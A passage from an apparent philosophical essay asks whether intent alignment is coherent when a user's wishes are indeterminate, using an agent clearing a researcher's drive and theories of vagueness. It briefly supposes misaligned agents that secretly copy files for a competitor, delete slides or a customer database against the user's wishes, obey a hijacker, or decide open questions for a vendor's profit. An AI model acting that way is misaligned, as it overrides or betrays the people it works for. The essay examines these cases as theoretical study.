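The experiment gives good evidence that people can lack a preference between two simple options, and that they can tell this apart from indifference when they are offered both answers. It doesn't show how often users lack a preference when they give instructions. Each option in the experiment involved two sums of money, and participants had nothing else to weigh. The researcher would have to weigh storage space against the small chance that a colleague will want to rerun an analysis next year, and no one has asked her to make that choice. The figure of 2 to 3% also depends on the experimenters' choice of gambles. They aimed for a range where they expected people to lack a preference, but added some easy comparisons.

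The rate could well be higher for decisions with several dimensions. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations, and 26% said at least once that they couldn't rank them. That share is lower than in the gambling experiment, but the surveys were of different kinds, so the two percentages don't show which domain has more gaps. Burone and Decancq leave open whether the cause is the difficulty of unfamiliar trade-offs, unfinished preferences or real incommensurability.

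Estimates of unresolved preference vary considerably with the method, even when the options are simple. Nielsen and Rigotti list earlier experiments in which 10% of participants showed indecision, 50 to 75% chose to randomise in a way that suggests imprecise preferences, and 87% said they were unsure about at least one price on a list. These percentages can't be assumed to apply to AI agents.

### Signs an agent could look for

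A single choice reveals almost nothing about whether a person is torn or indifferent, because in either state she will pick something if she has to. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to tell the two states apart from a pattern of choices. If the researcher is indifferent between two options, both should compare in the same way with any other option. If something beats one of them and not the other, as D+ beats D and not K, she isn't indifferent in the decision theorist's sense. In practice this takes a lot of data, and an agent clearing out a drive will see a handful of choices at most. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, find that testing choices against an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard and may even require an infinite dataset.

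Letting the user choose more than one option is a more practical approach. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gave 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them select as many items as they liked from each. Anyone who selected the whole menu would receive a random item from it, which is a risk only for someone who isn't indifferent. Of the 100 participants whose choices fitted standard theory reasonably well, 83% were indifferent between at least two items. An agent could similarly ask the researcher whether she would be happy for it to decide at random. She would presumably agree for the order of deletion and refuse for the logs. Her agreement would be imperfect evidence of indifference, since people sometimes randomise because they enjoy it, or say yes to be rid of a question.

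Putting off a decision at a cost suggests an unresolved preference, because an indifferent person has no reason to do it. In an experiment with headsets by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 35% of participants paid a small cost to choose later. But people also defer when none of the options is good enough. Hesitation is weaker evidence. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants took 10.5 seconds on average to say that they didn't know, against 9.7 for indifference and 8.8 for a strict preference, and the differences were not statistically significant at the usual level. Gerasimou found that people also slowed down when they selected several items, perhaps only because they had more boxes to tick.

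Most of these signs require the agent to ask the user to choose, which may lead her to form a new preference. If the agent has only the original instruction, it has to judge by the kind of detail that is missing. The gambling experiment offers a modest clue, since people reported indifference between similar options and gaps between dissimilar ones. Two orders of deletion are similar in that they leave the researcher with the same files, while keeping the logs and deleting them leave her with different ones.

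## Theories of vagueness applied to what a user intends

The 13-month-old planning document is open because "old" is vague, and not, like the logs, because the researcher is torn.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes a definition that C. S. Peirce gave in a 1902 dictionary entry. He called a statement vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible case in or out, had they thought of it. This uncertainty comes from the speaker's own unsettled habits of language, not from the hearer's ignorance. Some cases seem borderline only until someone finds a better test. For example, a boy may seem borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index. So the agent should first check whether anything else settles the matter, such as a habit of archiving plans after a year.

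Suppose also that "old" means "at least c months old", where any c from 6 to 18 is an admissible cut-off. The drive holds three files, aged 3, 13 and 30 months, and nobody needs any of them. The agent deletes the two older files and keeps the newest. Did it do what she meant?

The 30-month file is certainly old. It seems that a file one day younger must be old too, because nobody would draw the line between them. But repeating this argument about 800 times leads to the conclusion that the 3-month file is also old. This is the sorites paradox, and philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

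### A boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicists hold that there is an exact age at which a file becomes old, and that we can't know what it is. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, describes borderline cases as cases of unavoidable ignorance. He explains this ignorance by arguing that slight differences in how people use a vague word would move its boundary without anyone noticing, and that people know something only if they couldn't easily have been wrong.

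Suppose the cut-off for "old" happens to be 12 months and 20 days, and the researcher correctly believes that the planning document is old. If people had used the word a little more strictly, the cut-off might have been 13 months and 5 days, and she would have accepted the same sentence and been wrong. Her belief is therefore right only by luck, so it isn't knowledge, and checking the document's date more carefully wouldn't make it knowledge.

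On this view, the document either is old or isn't, and "the agent did what she meant" is either true or false. Neither the researcher nor the agent can find out which.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, calls the view "bizarre-seeming" but finds it attractive in that it leaves classical logic alone. There is also a short argument for it, which *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* calls Williamson's puzzle. Applied to the document, it runs:

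1. The document is old or it is not old.
2. If it is old, then it is a determinate fact that it is old.
3. If it is not old, then it is a determinate fact that it is not old.
4. So there is a determinate fact about whether it is old.

The same paper rejects the conclusion as "beyond belief". It objects that epistemicists treat whether a moderately rich man is rich like those questions about the inside of a black hole that may have answers we could never get. The unease is hard to explain away. *Vagueness*, a chapter written for the *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Language*, points out that we readily accept that some lottery ticket will win although nobody can know which. We don't so readily accept that there is a last day on which a file isn't old.

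People also don't react to borderline cases as they do to things they don't know. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, imagines someone who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. If asked whether it is at least 65% full, they should say "I don't know". If asked whether it is "pretty full", the same answer would mislead, because it suggests that they can't see the glass very well. Dorr's own theory is that our reluctance to answer has nothing to do with ignorance. This leads to a contradiction if nobody can know an indeterminate claim, and most philosophers think it is obvious that nobody can.

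Epistemicism is harder to believe about intentions than about words. Even if a community can fix the meaning of "old" without knowing the cut-off, that meaning leaves each speaker many possible uses, as the meaning of "tall" did. Schiffer (2017), in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning*, adds that even a word like "boy", which seems to have one fixed meaning, has a boundary that changes from one use to the next. We can say that Mary is marrying "a boy from Boston" when he is 27, but we misuse the word if we say that six men and one boy are professors in the department and the boy is a 27-year-old colleague. The boundary therefore has to come from the particular use, and the researcher's intention doesn't seem to supply one, though this doesn't refute epistemicism.

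### True on every cut-off

Supervaluationists think the conventions for using a word rule out some cut-offs for applying it but don't select one from the rest, which are all admissible. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every admissible cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. So it is true that the 30-month file is old and false that the 3-month file is. The planning document is old on admissible cut-offs up to 13 months and not old on higher ones, so "it is old" is neither true nor false.

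"The agent did what she meant" is then also neither true nor false, and it would have been neither if the agent had kept the document. Yet it is true that one of the two actions, deleting the document or keeping it, is what she meant, because on each cut-off one of them is right. A supervaluationist therefore accepts step 1 of Williamson's puzzle and rejects steps 2 and 3.

The theory works best on relations between files. Suppose there were a second planning document, 14 months old but otherwise just like the first. If the agent deleted the 13-month-old document and kept the 14-month-old one, no cut-off would make both choices right. The agent would therefore definitely not have done what she meant, although neither choice is definitely wrong by itself.

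Under supervaluationism, the sentence "there is an exact age at which she meant files to start going" is true, because each cut-off supplies such an age, but no statement naming the age is true. This is an odd thing to say about someone who never thought about exact ages. The supervaluationist has to persuade us that the sentence means only that any complete way of sharpening her instruction would include an exact age.

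### Satisfied to a degree

Degree theorists replace true and false with a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the degree to which a file is old rises evenly from 0 at 6 months to 1 at 18 months. The planning document, at 13 months, is then old to degree (13 − 6)/12, or about 0.58. Deleting it does what she meant to degree 0.58, and keeping it does so to degree 0.42. Under a common rule, a conjunction is as true as its least true part, so if the agent deletes the document, "the agent did what she meant" is also true to degree 0.58 for all three files together. On the usual account of the sorites, each step is slightly less than wholly true, and the small losses add up.

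This fits the sense that the document is more or less old. But the even rise was an arbitrary choice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes a different curve for "tall" that gives the probability that a man's height exceeds a threshold drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If we do the same for "old", with a mean of 12 months and a standard deviation of 3 months, the document scores 0.63 instead of 0.58, and nothing about the researcher makes either figure the right one.

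The rule for conjunctions also does not account for the relation between the two planning documents. The 14-month-old one is old to degree 0.67, so keeping it does what she meant to degree 0.33, and deleting the 13-month-old one does so to degree 0.58. Doing both therefore scores 0.33, although no cutoff for "old" would justify keeping the older document and deleting the newer one.

Deletion is all or nothing, so it isn't obvious what an agent should do with a document that scores 0.58 for being old. Sometimes an intermediate action is available. Williams, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, imagines someone who would pay a pound for a red apple and 95p for one that is nearly red. An agent could similarly treat the document as partly old by moving it to slower, cheaper storage instead of deleting it.

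### Indecision about where to draw the line

MacFarlane begins by supposing that we know exactly how tall Miguel is, and that he is a borderline case of a tall man. MacFarlane observes that we would naturally say "We could count Miguel as tall" or "I can't decide whether to count Miguel as tall." We wouldn't say "Miguel might be tall" or "I can't tell whether Miguel is tall", since that would suggest that we were unsure of his height. But if we can't see whether Miguel is taller than a certain pole, we say that he might be. It would be strange to say that we could count him as taller, because whether he is taller isn't up to us.

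MacFarlane concludes that in borderline cases we haven't decided where to draw the line. His earlier paper *Vagueness as Indecision* gives the example of a new worker at an apple-sorting plant who can see exactly how big every apple is. When the supervisor says "That's a large one", the worker learns nothing about the apple's size. The supervisor is proposing a plan to count apples of that size and above as large, and the worker accepts it by sorting the same way.

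The researcher's plans for the word "old" are partial, because they fit every cut-off from 6 to 18 months. She hasn't decided whether the planning document counts as old, so there is no hidden answer to find. The truth of "the agent did what she meant" depends on the same decision, because anyone who says this knowing the file's age is partly proposing to count 13 months as old. If the researcher looks over the drive afterwards and says, "Yes, that's what I meant," she is setting a cut-off rather than remembering one.

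MacFarlane explains the appeal of the sorites in the same way. Two people planning a birthday party agree to get at least 15 balloons. One then suggests 16, and the other has no obvious reason to refuse, but they can't keep adding balloons forever. A user could face the same problem if her agent kept asking her to approve a slightly newer file. People can also draw a sharp line when they have a use for one. Official maps of Britain once set the minimum height of a mountain at 1,000 feet, and MacFarlane mentions a film in which villagers near Cardiff carry material up their local hill to raise it above that height.

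The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that speakers have this freedom. It says that nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it to. It adds that people become less confident when they learn that a case is borderline. A professor who has called Martha a woman, and then learns that she is younger than she looks, says only that she might be one and might not. MacFarlane finds this kind of remark out of place, but his evidence concerns people who know the relevant facts, and the professor may not know Martha's exact age. His apples also suggest that speakers have considerable freedom. Shown the same eleven apples, we can ask for "the large one" or "the four large ones", and the hearer will hand over one apple in the first case and four in the second.

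Buchanan instead grants, for the sake of argument, that vagueness is indecision, but denies that this explains how people communicate. Suppose he says "I should smoke", meaning roughly that he plans to have a cigarette soon. Taken strictly, his words fit any plan on which he smokes something, including notebook paper in a pipe outdoors in subzero cold, and nobody's plans are that open. His real plan is narrower, but a hearer can't tell it apart from countless others that differ from it by a minute or a choice of hat. So he couldn't reasonably intend the hearer to recognise any one partly decided plan. Nor can he say that it is indeterminate which plan he asserted, because asserting something requires intending to communicate it, and he definitely didn't intend to communicate any one of these plans.

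This is a serious difficulty for MacFarlane's account of conversation. It is less serious for what he would say about the planning document, because that requires only that the researcher's plans leave the document open. But it does show that the agent has two problems. The researcher hasn't decided on a cut-off, and the agent can't tell from "the old stuff" exactly which cut-offs she has ruled out.

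### Whether 6 and 18 are sharp

The admissible range was exact only because the example stipulated exact limits. Nothing in the researcher's intention makes a file that is 5 months and 29 days old definitely not old, but a file two days older a borderline case. Similarly, twilight is the borderline between day and night, but we are just as unsure when twilight begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, though several, including Wright in later work, think it is an illusion.

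Supervaluationists wanted to avoid one inexplicable boundary and now seem to have two. The reply associated with Rosanna Keefe is that "admissible" is also a vague word, so the range has no sharp ends. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, argues that her theory still can't accommodate higher-order vagueness, and turns instead to fuzzy logic, a form of degree theory. But the Routledge chapter *Vagueness* finds the problem more pressing for degree theorists, and the worked example supports this, because on the even scale 6 months is the exact age after which a file starts to be old to any degree.

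Epistemicists have the least trouble here, because they already accept boundaries that we can't know and can add that we don't know exactly where our ignorance begins. MacFarlane similarly accepts an exact range of cut-offs that the people in a conversation haven't jointly ruled out, but denies that they have to know where it ends. When they all know something together, they know that they do, but they can lack such shared knowledge without realizing it. This unknown boundary is easier to accept than Williamson's, because it depends on what people have ruled out so far and not on a hidden fact about the meaning of "old".

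None of this affects the 3-month and 30-month files, which are well away from the edges of the range. It would matter if an agent took the range literally and deleted everything older than 18 months as if she had clearly asked for that.

### Schiffer's argument that there is nothing she meant

Theories of vagueness mostly address when a word like "old" applies to a document. Schiffer instead asks what a speaker means when using a vague word, and concludes that there is no such thing as what the speaker means.

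His target is a programme that began with Paul Grice, which explains the meaning of words by what speakers mean, and what speakers mean by their intentions. On this view, to mean something is roughly to intend one's audience to believe a particular proposition, partly by recognising that intention. In Schiffer's example, a woman in a park is calling for Billy, and Tom tells her, "A boy was here a little while ago." "Boy", "here" and "a little while ago" are all vague. Schiffer considers four answers to the question of which proposition Tom meant:

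- He meant one precise proposition, but it is indefinite whether he meant it.
- There are many precise propositions, and for each of them it is indefinite whether he meant it.
- He meant one proposition that is itself vague.
- There are many vague propositions, and for each of them it is indefinite whether he meant it.

The first answer requires "here" to refer to an area with exact edges. Tom had no such area in mind, the woman couldn't have worked out which one it was, and he had no way of thinking about one area that distinguished it from uncountably many nearly identical ones. These reasons apply to every precise area, so Tom definitely didn't mean any of the precise propositions, and the second answer fails too. Vague areas, if there are such things, differ from one another just as finely, so the other two answers also fail. Schiffer concludes that Tom meant no proposition, and that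 intention-based theories of meaning fail because almost everything people say is vague.

Schiffer extends the argument to beliefs and intentions, and says that vague ones aren't relations to propositions either. If he is right, it wouldn't help to talk about the researcher's intention instead of what she meant by her words. Her vague intention would have no propositional content, so we couldn't define an aligned agent as one whose aim matches that content.

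But Schiffer thinks Tom did say something. Tom's remark was definitely true if a five-year-old boy was within three metres of him eight minutes earlier, and definitely false if the only person within a kilometre of him in the previous two hours was a woman of ninety. According to Schiffer, though, there can't be a complete set of the situations that would make it definitely true. He admits that it is far from clear what kind of theory could explain this, and claims only to have found a new paradox.

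In the planning document example, the user definitely meant none of the cut-offs, so the argument rules out saying that she meant one of them and it is indefinite which. The cut-offs are admissible because they complete her instruction in ways that fit what she has settled. They don't also have to be candidates for what she had in mind.

### What an agent would do differently

The choice of theory affects how an agent can use probabilities. An epistemicist can let the agent assign a probability of, say, 0.58 to her having meant the document to go, and weigh this like any other unknown. On the degree view, the agent's confidence that she meant this should equal the degree to which it is true. Some supervaluationists say the agent should have no confidence in either answer. MacFarlane thinks it makes no sense to assign a probability to where the line is while nobody has drawn it.

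Predicting what the researcher would decide doesn't solve this problem, just as it didn't with the logs. MacFarlane describes Mary, who will devote her life to either farming or the arts. She prefers the country if she farms and the city if she chooses the arts, and she thinks it 80% likely that she will choose the arts. This doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that she prefers the city, because for now she has only the two conditional preferences.

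The difference shows when an instruction contains several vague words. Suppose she had asked the agent to delete files that are old, bulky and unimportant, and one file is a borderline case of all three. If the agent treats these as independent unknowns, each with a probability of one half, it will calculate a one in eight chance that the file meets all three conditions and keep it fairly confidently. Schiffer pointed out in earlier work, which MacFarlane discusses, that people don't react this way. When someone is borderline tall, bald, smart and funny, we are about as ambivalent about the whole description as about each part. If the epistemicists are wrong, an agent that handles vagueness as ordinary uncertainty will tend to read lists of vague conditions too narrowly.

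On all four theories, the 3-month file should stay and the 30-month file should go. On all four, though for different reasons, the agent cannot find out whether the researcher meant the planning document to go, however closely it studies her intention. Williams suggests asking a more practical question, and illustrates it with an example he credits to Daniel Elstein. A cook following a meringue recipe has to whip the egg whites until they just form stiff peaks and then add the sugar. The cook should count the whites as stiff when adding the sugar will make good meringues, and it would be perverse to ask whether they are really just stiff.

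Whether to count a 13-month-old document as old could likewise depend on the purpose of the clear-out, such as making sure nobody opens a superseded plan during the demo. But the purpose may leave the choice open too. Williams says that in a paint shop it can be fine to shelve a reddish orange with either the reds or the oranges, though not with the greens.

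## The argument that indeterminate intent leaves intent alignment undefined

Where the researcher hasn't settled a point, as with the logs and the planning document, a sceptic about intent alignment says that there is also no answer to whether the agent is aligned with her. The argument has four premises:

1. A system is intent-aligned with a user only if it is trying to do what the user wants.
2. On any point the system has to decide, there is an answer to whether it is trying to do what the user wants only if there is a fact about what the user wants on that point.
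3. On many of these points there is no such fact.
4. If the system fills the gap by judgement, it doesn't supply the missing fact. It puts something else in place of the user's intent, either a choice of its own or the will of an idealized user who has thought the matter through.

The conclusion is that on those points the claim "this system is intent-aligned" is neither true nor false.

The argument depends mainly on premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 is meant to rule out the reply that good judgement closes the gap. The conclusion needs a small exception, because an agent that secretly copies the researcher's files for a competitor is misaligned whatever she thinks about the logs.

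This conclusion applies only to the logs, not to the recordings or the database. To show that the whole notion of intent alignment is undefined, a more ambitious sceptic needs a further premise, for instance that an agent is aligned in carrying out an instruction only if it is aligned on every point the instruction raises.

### Rogero's dilemma

Joe Rogero's *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, the post Herd replied to in October 2025, comes close to the global conclusion. Rogero published it on 7 October as part of *Against Muddling Through*, a LessWrong sequence that mainly criticises plans to have AI systems do most of the work of aligning later ones. So the intent at issue belongs to an AI company's developers, and the system is one they would trust with their research.

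Rogero presents the post as a report of confusion, not a proof. The idea of an AI fully aligned with a person's values might make sense, but Rogero can't see what it would mean for an AI to be mostly aligned with a person's intent, because neither people nor institutions have a single coherent intent.

The instruction "Optimize this processor" doesn't specify how far to go or what sacrifices are acceptable, so a system could respond with anything from a hacky shortcut to a plan for covering the Earth in processors. Developers will also want code that is both fast and easy to maintain, and the system has to guess how much of one they would give up for the other. Sometimes they will ask for something that they would themselves consider horrible, and then the system should refuse. In each case it has to infer what developers would endorse from indirect evidence, when they don't fully understand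 their own values.

If the system makes all these judgements well, Rogero thinks it has in effect implemented its developers' coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. That is a far more ambitious target than doing what the developers ask. If the system falls short, what it wants must at some point diverge from what the developers want, and Rogero expects this to happen before an AI is smart enough to do alignment research better than the best humans. There may be a stable region between these two outcomes, but Rogero has no clear picture of it and thinks divergence is much more likely than implementing the developers' extrapolated volition.

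If the dilemma is sound, it also gives people less reason for the common fear that someone will seize power with an AI that obeys only them. Rogero considers that danger remote because an AI that reliably obeyed one person would already be a nearly complete solution to alignment.

The dilemma conflates having conflicting wishes with having no wish at all, as when a person has never thought about the logs. In the second case it is hard to see how the breakdown could happen. If the researcher has no wish about the logs, an agent doesn't depart from her wishes by deleting them or by keeping them. She may be upset when she finds the empty folder, but that shows a wish she formed on finding it. The second horn therefore requires the developers to have an answer that the system gets wrong, which premise 3 denies.

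The first horn has a similar weakness. An agent can do something with a folder of logs without extrapolating the researcher's whole outlook, and extrapolating it might not help. She might decide to keep the logs if she first talked to the colleague who ran the old analysis, and to delete them if she first saw the storage bill, and nothing about her determines which an idealized version of her would do first.

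So the dilemma is most serious when people have answers that are hard to work out. It gives good reason to expect intent alignment to be difficult for systems with wide discretion, but it doesn't show that the notion is undefined.

### How many points are open

Herd's defence of short-term intent alignment against Rogero bears on premise 3, because an instruction given a minute ago usually has a definite intention behind it. He suggested that even over the long term, a system could follow somebody's intent when they have formed a specific one.

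Rogero answered with the example of a disgruntled programmer who takes over the channel the developers use to instruct the AI. If the AI obeys the programmer, then either it can't recognise a hijacking or it cares only about the instructions it receives and not about what its developers want. If it ignores the programmer, it must have some other way of telling what the developers want, and Rogero thinks an AI that could do this reliably would be hard to distinguish from one aligned with them for the long term.

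This is a fair challenge to the idea that following short-term instructions is a modest goal. But it gives little support to premise 3, because the developers' intent here is about as definite as intent can be. They don't want a hijacker running their system, even if they never said so or thought of it. Their other commitments imply this, just as the researcher's commitments determine what should happen to the live customer database.

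The researcher's own request is a better answer to Herd. It is short-term and sincere, and nobody has tampered with it, but it still doesn't settle the question about the logs. Herd can reply that such unsettled points are rare, as gaps were in Nielsen and Rigotti's gambling experiment, and he may be right.

Even a low rate of open points adds up when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose that one point in a hundred is open, independently of the others. An agent that decides 100 points in a task then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of meeting at least one open point. Herd could therefore be right about nearly every point, and most long tasks would still contain an open one. How much this matters depends on what is at stake in the task and whether one open point spoils all of it.

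Some apparent gaps in intent are also not real. In the comments under his 2018 post, Christiano argued that he has preferences about what his robot does but could still give the wrong answer when asked what they are, because they can depend on facts he doesn't know. The logs might be an example. Suppose the only program that can read them stopped working last year. The researcher is torn because she thinks a colleague might want to rerun the analysis, but no colleague can. Her settled aims and the facts then favour deletion, and an agent that checked the file format would know more about what she wants than she does.

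Premise 3 depends on cases in which the user's intention is still indeterminate after such facts are taken into account. These cases are probably rarer than a sceptic would like, but the logs are one example if the program still works and she is torn about whether the chance of a rerun is worth the space they take up.

### Trying to do what nobody has settled

Premise 2 is the most doubtful. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent years looking for it. Vulcan does not exist, but there is still a clear answer to whether they were trying to find it.

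The same goes for Christiano's definition on its de dicto reading. It describes the agent's motive, and an agent can have a definite motive of doing whatever the researcher wants even if, on some point, she wants nothing in particular. Herd has described a similar design, in which an AI's goal would be, loosely speaking, a pointer to someone else's goals. A program can contain a null pointer and still be well defined, though it should include an instruction for that case.

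One difficulty with the comparison is that the astronomers believed in Vulcan. Somebody who knows the planet doesn't exist can't seriously keep looking for it. Similarly, an agent that wrongly thinks the researcher has a view about the logs can try to act on her view, but it is odd to say this of an agent that knows she has none. If the de dicto reply covered only the first agent, a system would stop being aligned on a point as soon as it learned that the user had no view about it.

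Treating the motive as conditional solves the problem. A hotel night porter's job is to do whatever the guests ask. On a night when nobody rings, he is still doing his job, because he would have answered if someone had. Likewise, an agent can be disposed to act on any wish the researcher has about the logs while knowing that she currently has none.

The sceptic can reply that the standard for trying is now too easy to meet. If the agent counts as trying to do what the user wants whether it keeps the logs or deletes them, almost anything it might do seems to count.

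Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raised a more general version of this worry in a comment on Christiano's post. She considers intent alignment "too ill-defined" and, where it is well defined, too weak to deal with the urgent part of the problem. Her example is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from a person's behaviour a reward function, a score that the person seems to be trying to maximise. If the system makes bad assumptions about human behaviour, it may infer and pursue an entirely wrong reward function. One could say that it is trying to do what the person wants but is mistaken. Kosoy asks where such a mistake ends and pursuing something unrelated begins. She suspects that the answer depends on how we choose to interpret the algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

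She also imagines a system that maximises the expected value of a built-in symbol for the user's "true reward", which by definition stands for whatever the user truly wants. Everything the system does wrong counts as an innocent mistake, but it could do anything unless its designers build in some assumptions about the true reward.

Evidence about the user may not help such a system. In an interview on AXRP (2020), Filan asked the alignment researcher Rohin Shah how to distinguish a person who perfectly pursues one reward function from a person who always does the worst possible thing according to the opposite function. Shah agreed that this is impossible without further assumptions, and that a system trained only to match human behaviour would learn nonsense.

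To see what this does to the true-reward system, let r be a reward function on which the researcher wants her slides kept. Two hypotheses fit her behaviour equally well: that she wants r and always acts for the best, or that she wants −r and always acts for the worst. Since both predict the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

odds after watching her = odds before watching her × 1.

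If the system initially favours the perverse hypothesis by nine to one, watching her back up the slides every evening for a year won't change those odds. So it deletes the slides, and in a very thin sense of "trying", it is trying to do what she wants.

The person may have definite wishes in both Kosoy's example and this one, so neither supports premise 3. They concern the other half of Christiano's phrase, the word "trying", and show that having the right symbol in the right place isn't enough to count as trying.

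Shah replied that the system in her first example, as she described it, wasn't intent-aligned, though he could see that the matter was fuzzy. He agreed that this judgment depends on how one interprets the algorithm, but thought an interpretation could still provide a lot of evidence about whether the system was safe. He also agreed that alignment can't depend only on the action a system picks in one situation, and accepted that it might depend on what the system would do in others.

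This last suggestion provides the test that the de dicto reply needs, which is what the agent would have done if the researcher had said "keep the logs" and if she had said "delete them". An agent that is trying to do what she wants would have followed either instruction. One that clears as much space as it can regardless of her wishes would have deleted the logs even if she had said to keep them. The perverse system also fails, because it would take her saying "keep" as evidence that she wants them gone. Christiano's apple buyer passes, because he would have bought oranges if H had asked for them.

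The test compares the agent's behaviour across wishes the researcher might have had, so it doesn't matter that she has none now. Premise 2 is therefore false if it concerns what the agent is trying to do. A related claim about results is true: the question of whether the agent *did* what she wanted with the logs has an answer only if she wanted something.

The rejoinder still has some force. Two agents could both be disposed to follow any wish the researcher had about the logs, and so pass the same test. When she has no wish, both keep the logs. The first does so because it keeps anything a colleague might conceivably use, and the second because it comes from a storage company that bills by the gigabyte. Most people would trust the first and not the second. Perhaps the second is misaligned because the researcher wants open questions about her files decided in her interests rather than somebody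 else's. That seems likely, but then a further wish of hers, rather than her lack of a view about the logs, rules out the second agent.

### Filling a gap and overriding a wish

According to Premise 4, an agent that uses its judgement replaces the user's intent with something else. This is true of an agent that deletes the colleague's recordings because it thinks the team would be better off without them, since the researcher has a wish about the recordings and the agent acts against it. But the researcher has no wish about the logs, so an agent that uses its judgement about them is not replacing the researcher's intent.

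People often leave choices to others without feeling overridden. Someone who orders a £30 bunch of flowers and leaves the choice to the florist gets what they asked for, even though the florist decided on tulips. The florist added that detail within the limits the customer had set, rather than discovering it in an intention the customer already had.

The florist comparison works less well for the logs than for the order of deletion. The customer is happy for the florist to choose, but the researcher is torn. If the agent deletes the logs, she can complain that it made a decision she would have wanted to make herself. Her complaint rests on a separate and possibly definite wish about who decides, so she can make it even if she didn't want the logs kept. Christiano's definition covers such wishes, as it covers H's preferences about being asked. So an agent can go wrong by deciding something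 the user hasn't decided, even if none of the options would have been wrong in itself.

The other half of premise 4 concerns the idealized user. In the comments on his post, Christiano told the computer engineer Wei Dai that by "want" he means some idealization that is hard to define, not a person's momentary wish. He thinks ordinary English already idealizes a little. If someone helping you get what you want fails to mention a consideration that would completely change your mind, you would say they had made a mistake. Dai objected that people usually take "want" to mean what someone currently understands themselves to want, and that the idealized sense was bound to confuse them.

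Both have a point, and which matters more depends on the case. An agent that reminds itself of the promise about the recordings is idealizing in Christiano's mild sense, because it goes by what the researcher would say if she remembered all her commitments, and this doesn't replace her will. In the case of the logs, however, she might know every relevant fact and still be torn. An idealized researcher who has made up her mind differs from the real one by a decision as well as by information, so premise 4 is right here that the agent would be following somebody else.

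This doesn't rule out the agent using its picture of the idealized researcher as a guide, which may be as good a way as any of choosing something she can live with. But the agent would be wrong to report afterwards that it had done what she wanted.

Kosoy's preferred alternative to intent alignment doesn't avoid the gap either. She would rather prove a bound on "subjective regret", meaning that, given a suitable prior and realistic assumptions, the system's expected shortfall from the best it could have done stays small. This requires a standard for "best", and if the standard is what the user prefers, somebody has to define the shortfall when the user prefers neither option. Shah complained that such approaches "pass the buck" by requiring a well-specified range of hypotheses about the reward. Kosoy's proposal does include components for users who give no answer, contradict themselves or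 change their preferences, and Shah expected an intent-aligned system to have similar features.

### One open point and the whole instruction

The premise that an agent must be aligned on every point leads to the global conclusion. That premise has some plausibility, because the researcher gave one instruction and wants to know whether the agent carried it out.

On this premise, "The agent did what she wanted" is a long conjunction, with one part for each point. The conjunction is false if any part is false. If no part is false but some part has no truth value, then on the usual ways of handling such gaps the conjunction has none either, unless the parts depend on one another as they did for the two planning documents. So an agent that wipes the customer database has definitely failed, even though what she wanted done with the logs is unsettled. An agent that spares the database and the recordings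 and clears the obvious junk has neither definitely failed nor definitely succeeded, whatever it does with the logs.

The global conclusion is therefore too strong even if we grant its extra premise. Open points prevent us from saying that an agent is fully aligned with the researcher's intent, but they never prevent us from saying that it went against the researcher's wishes, which is what most worries people like Christiano.

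We could also drop the demand for complete success, and Christiano once suggested a way to do this in reply to Dai. He said that if H's wants are vague enough that several different preferences count as "what H wants", we might call A aligned with H when everything A is trying to do is what H wants. He added that this wasn't great either. Suppose one such preference favours keeping the logs and another favours deleting them. An agent that aims to do either is aligned if its aim only has to fit one of these preferences, but not if it has to fit all of them.

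The permissive version is clearly better, but it checks the agent's aims one at a time, so an agent that kept the older of the two planning documents and deleted the newer one would pass. It should instead require that at least one admissible reading fit everything the agent is doing. With that change, most instructions with open points can have an aligned response, and usually several.

Dai asked Christiano about a faithful imitation of a well-meaning human that works with a superintelligent question-answerer, or "oracle". The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the oracle working towards something harmful, and Dai wanted to know whether the combined system is aligned. Christiano replied that it isn't aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. Dai concluded that intent alignment is then a property of a system together with a situation, and asked when one could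 call the system itself aligned.

We judge people in the same way, so this need not be another sign of incoherence. An accountant can be honest even if there is no fact about whether some of their borderline expense claims were honest. It would be different if most of their claims were borderline, or if the borderline ones accounted for most of the money.

The local conclusion holds only for results. If the researcher has no wish about the logs even once she knows the facts, there is no fact about whether the agent did what she wanted with them. There can still be a fact about whether it was trying to do what she wanted, and the conclusion doesn't extend to the database or the recordings. But knowing that its motive is sound doesn't help the agent decide whether to keep or delete the logs, because that motive is compatible with either choice.

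## The reply that only the high-stakes parts need a definite intention

A defender of intent alignment can accept that there is no answer about the logs or the 13-month-old planning document, but argue that this matters little because people mainly need an agent not to do anything terrible. The target is then well defined enough if all admissible readings of an instruction rule out the seriously bad actions, even if they differ over the rest.

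The agreement has to be fairly strict. For each admissible reading r, let F(r) be the actions that r forbids, and let S(r) be those actions in F(r) that would be seriously bad if r were what the user meant. The reply then requires that

any action in S(r), for any admissible r, is also in F(r′) for every other admissible r′.

The readings need to share more than a few prohibitions. They could all require the agent to protect the customer database, even though losing the logs would be a disaster on one reading and deleting them would be required on another.

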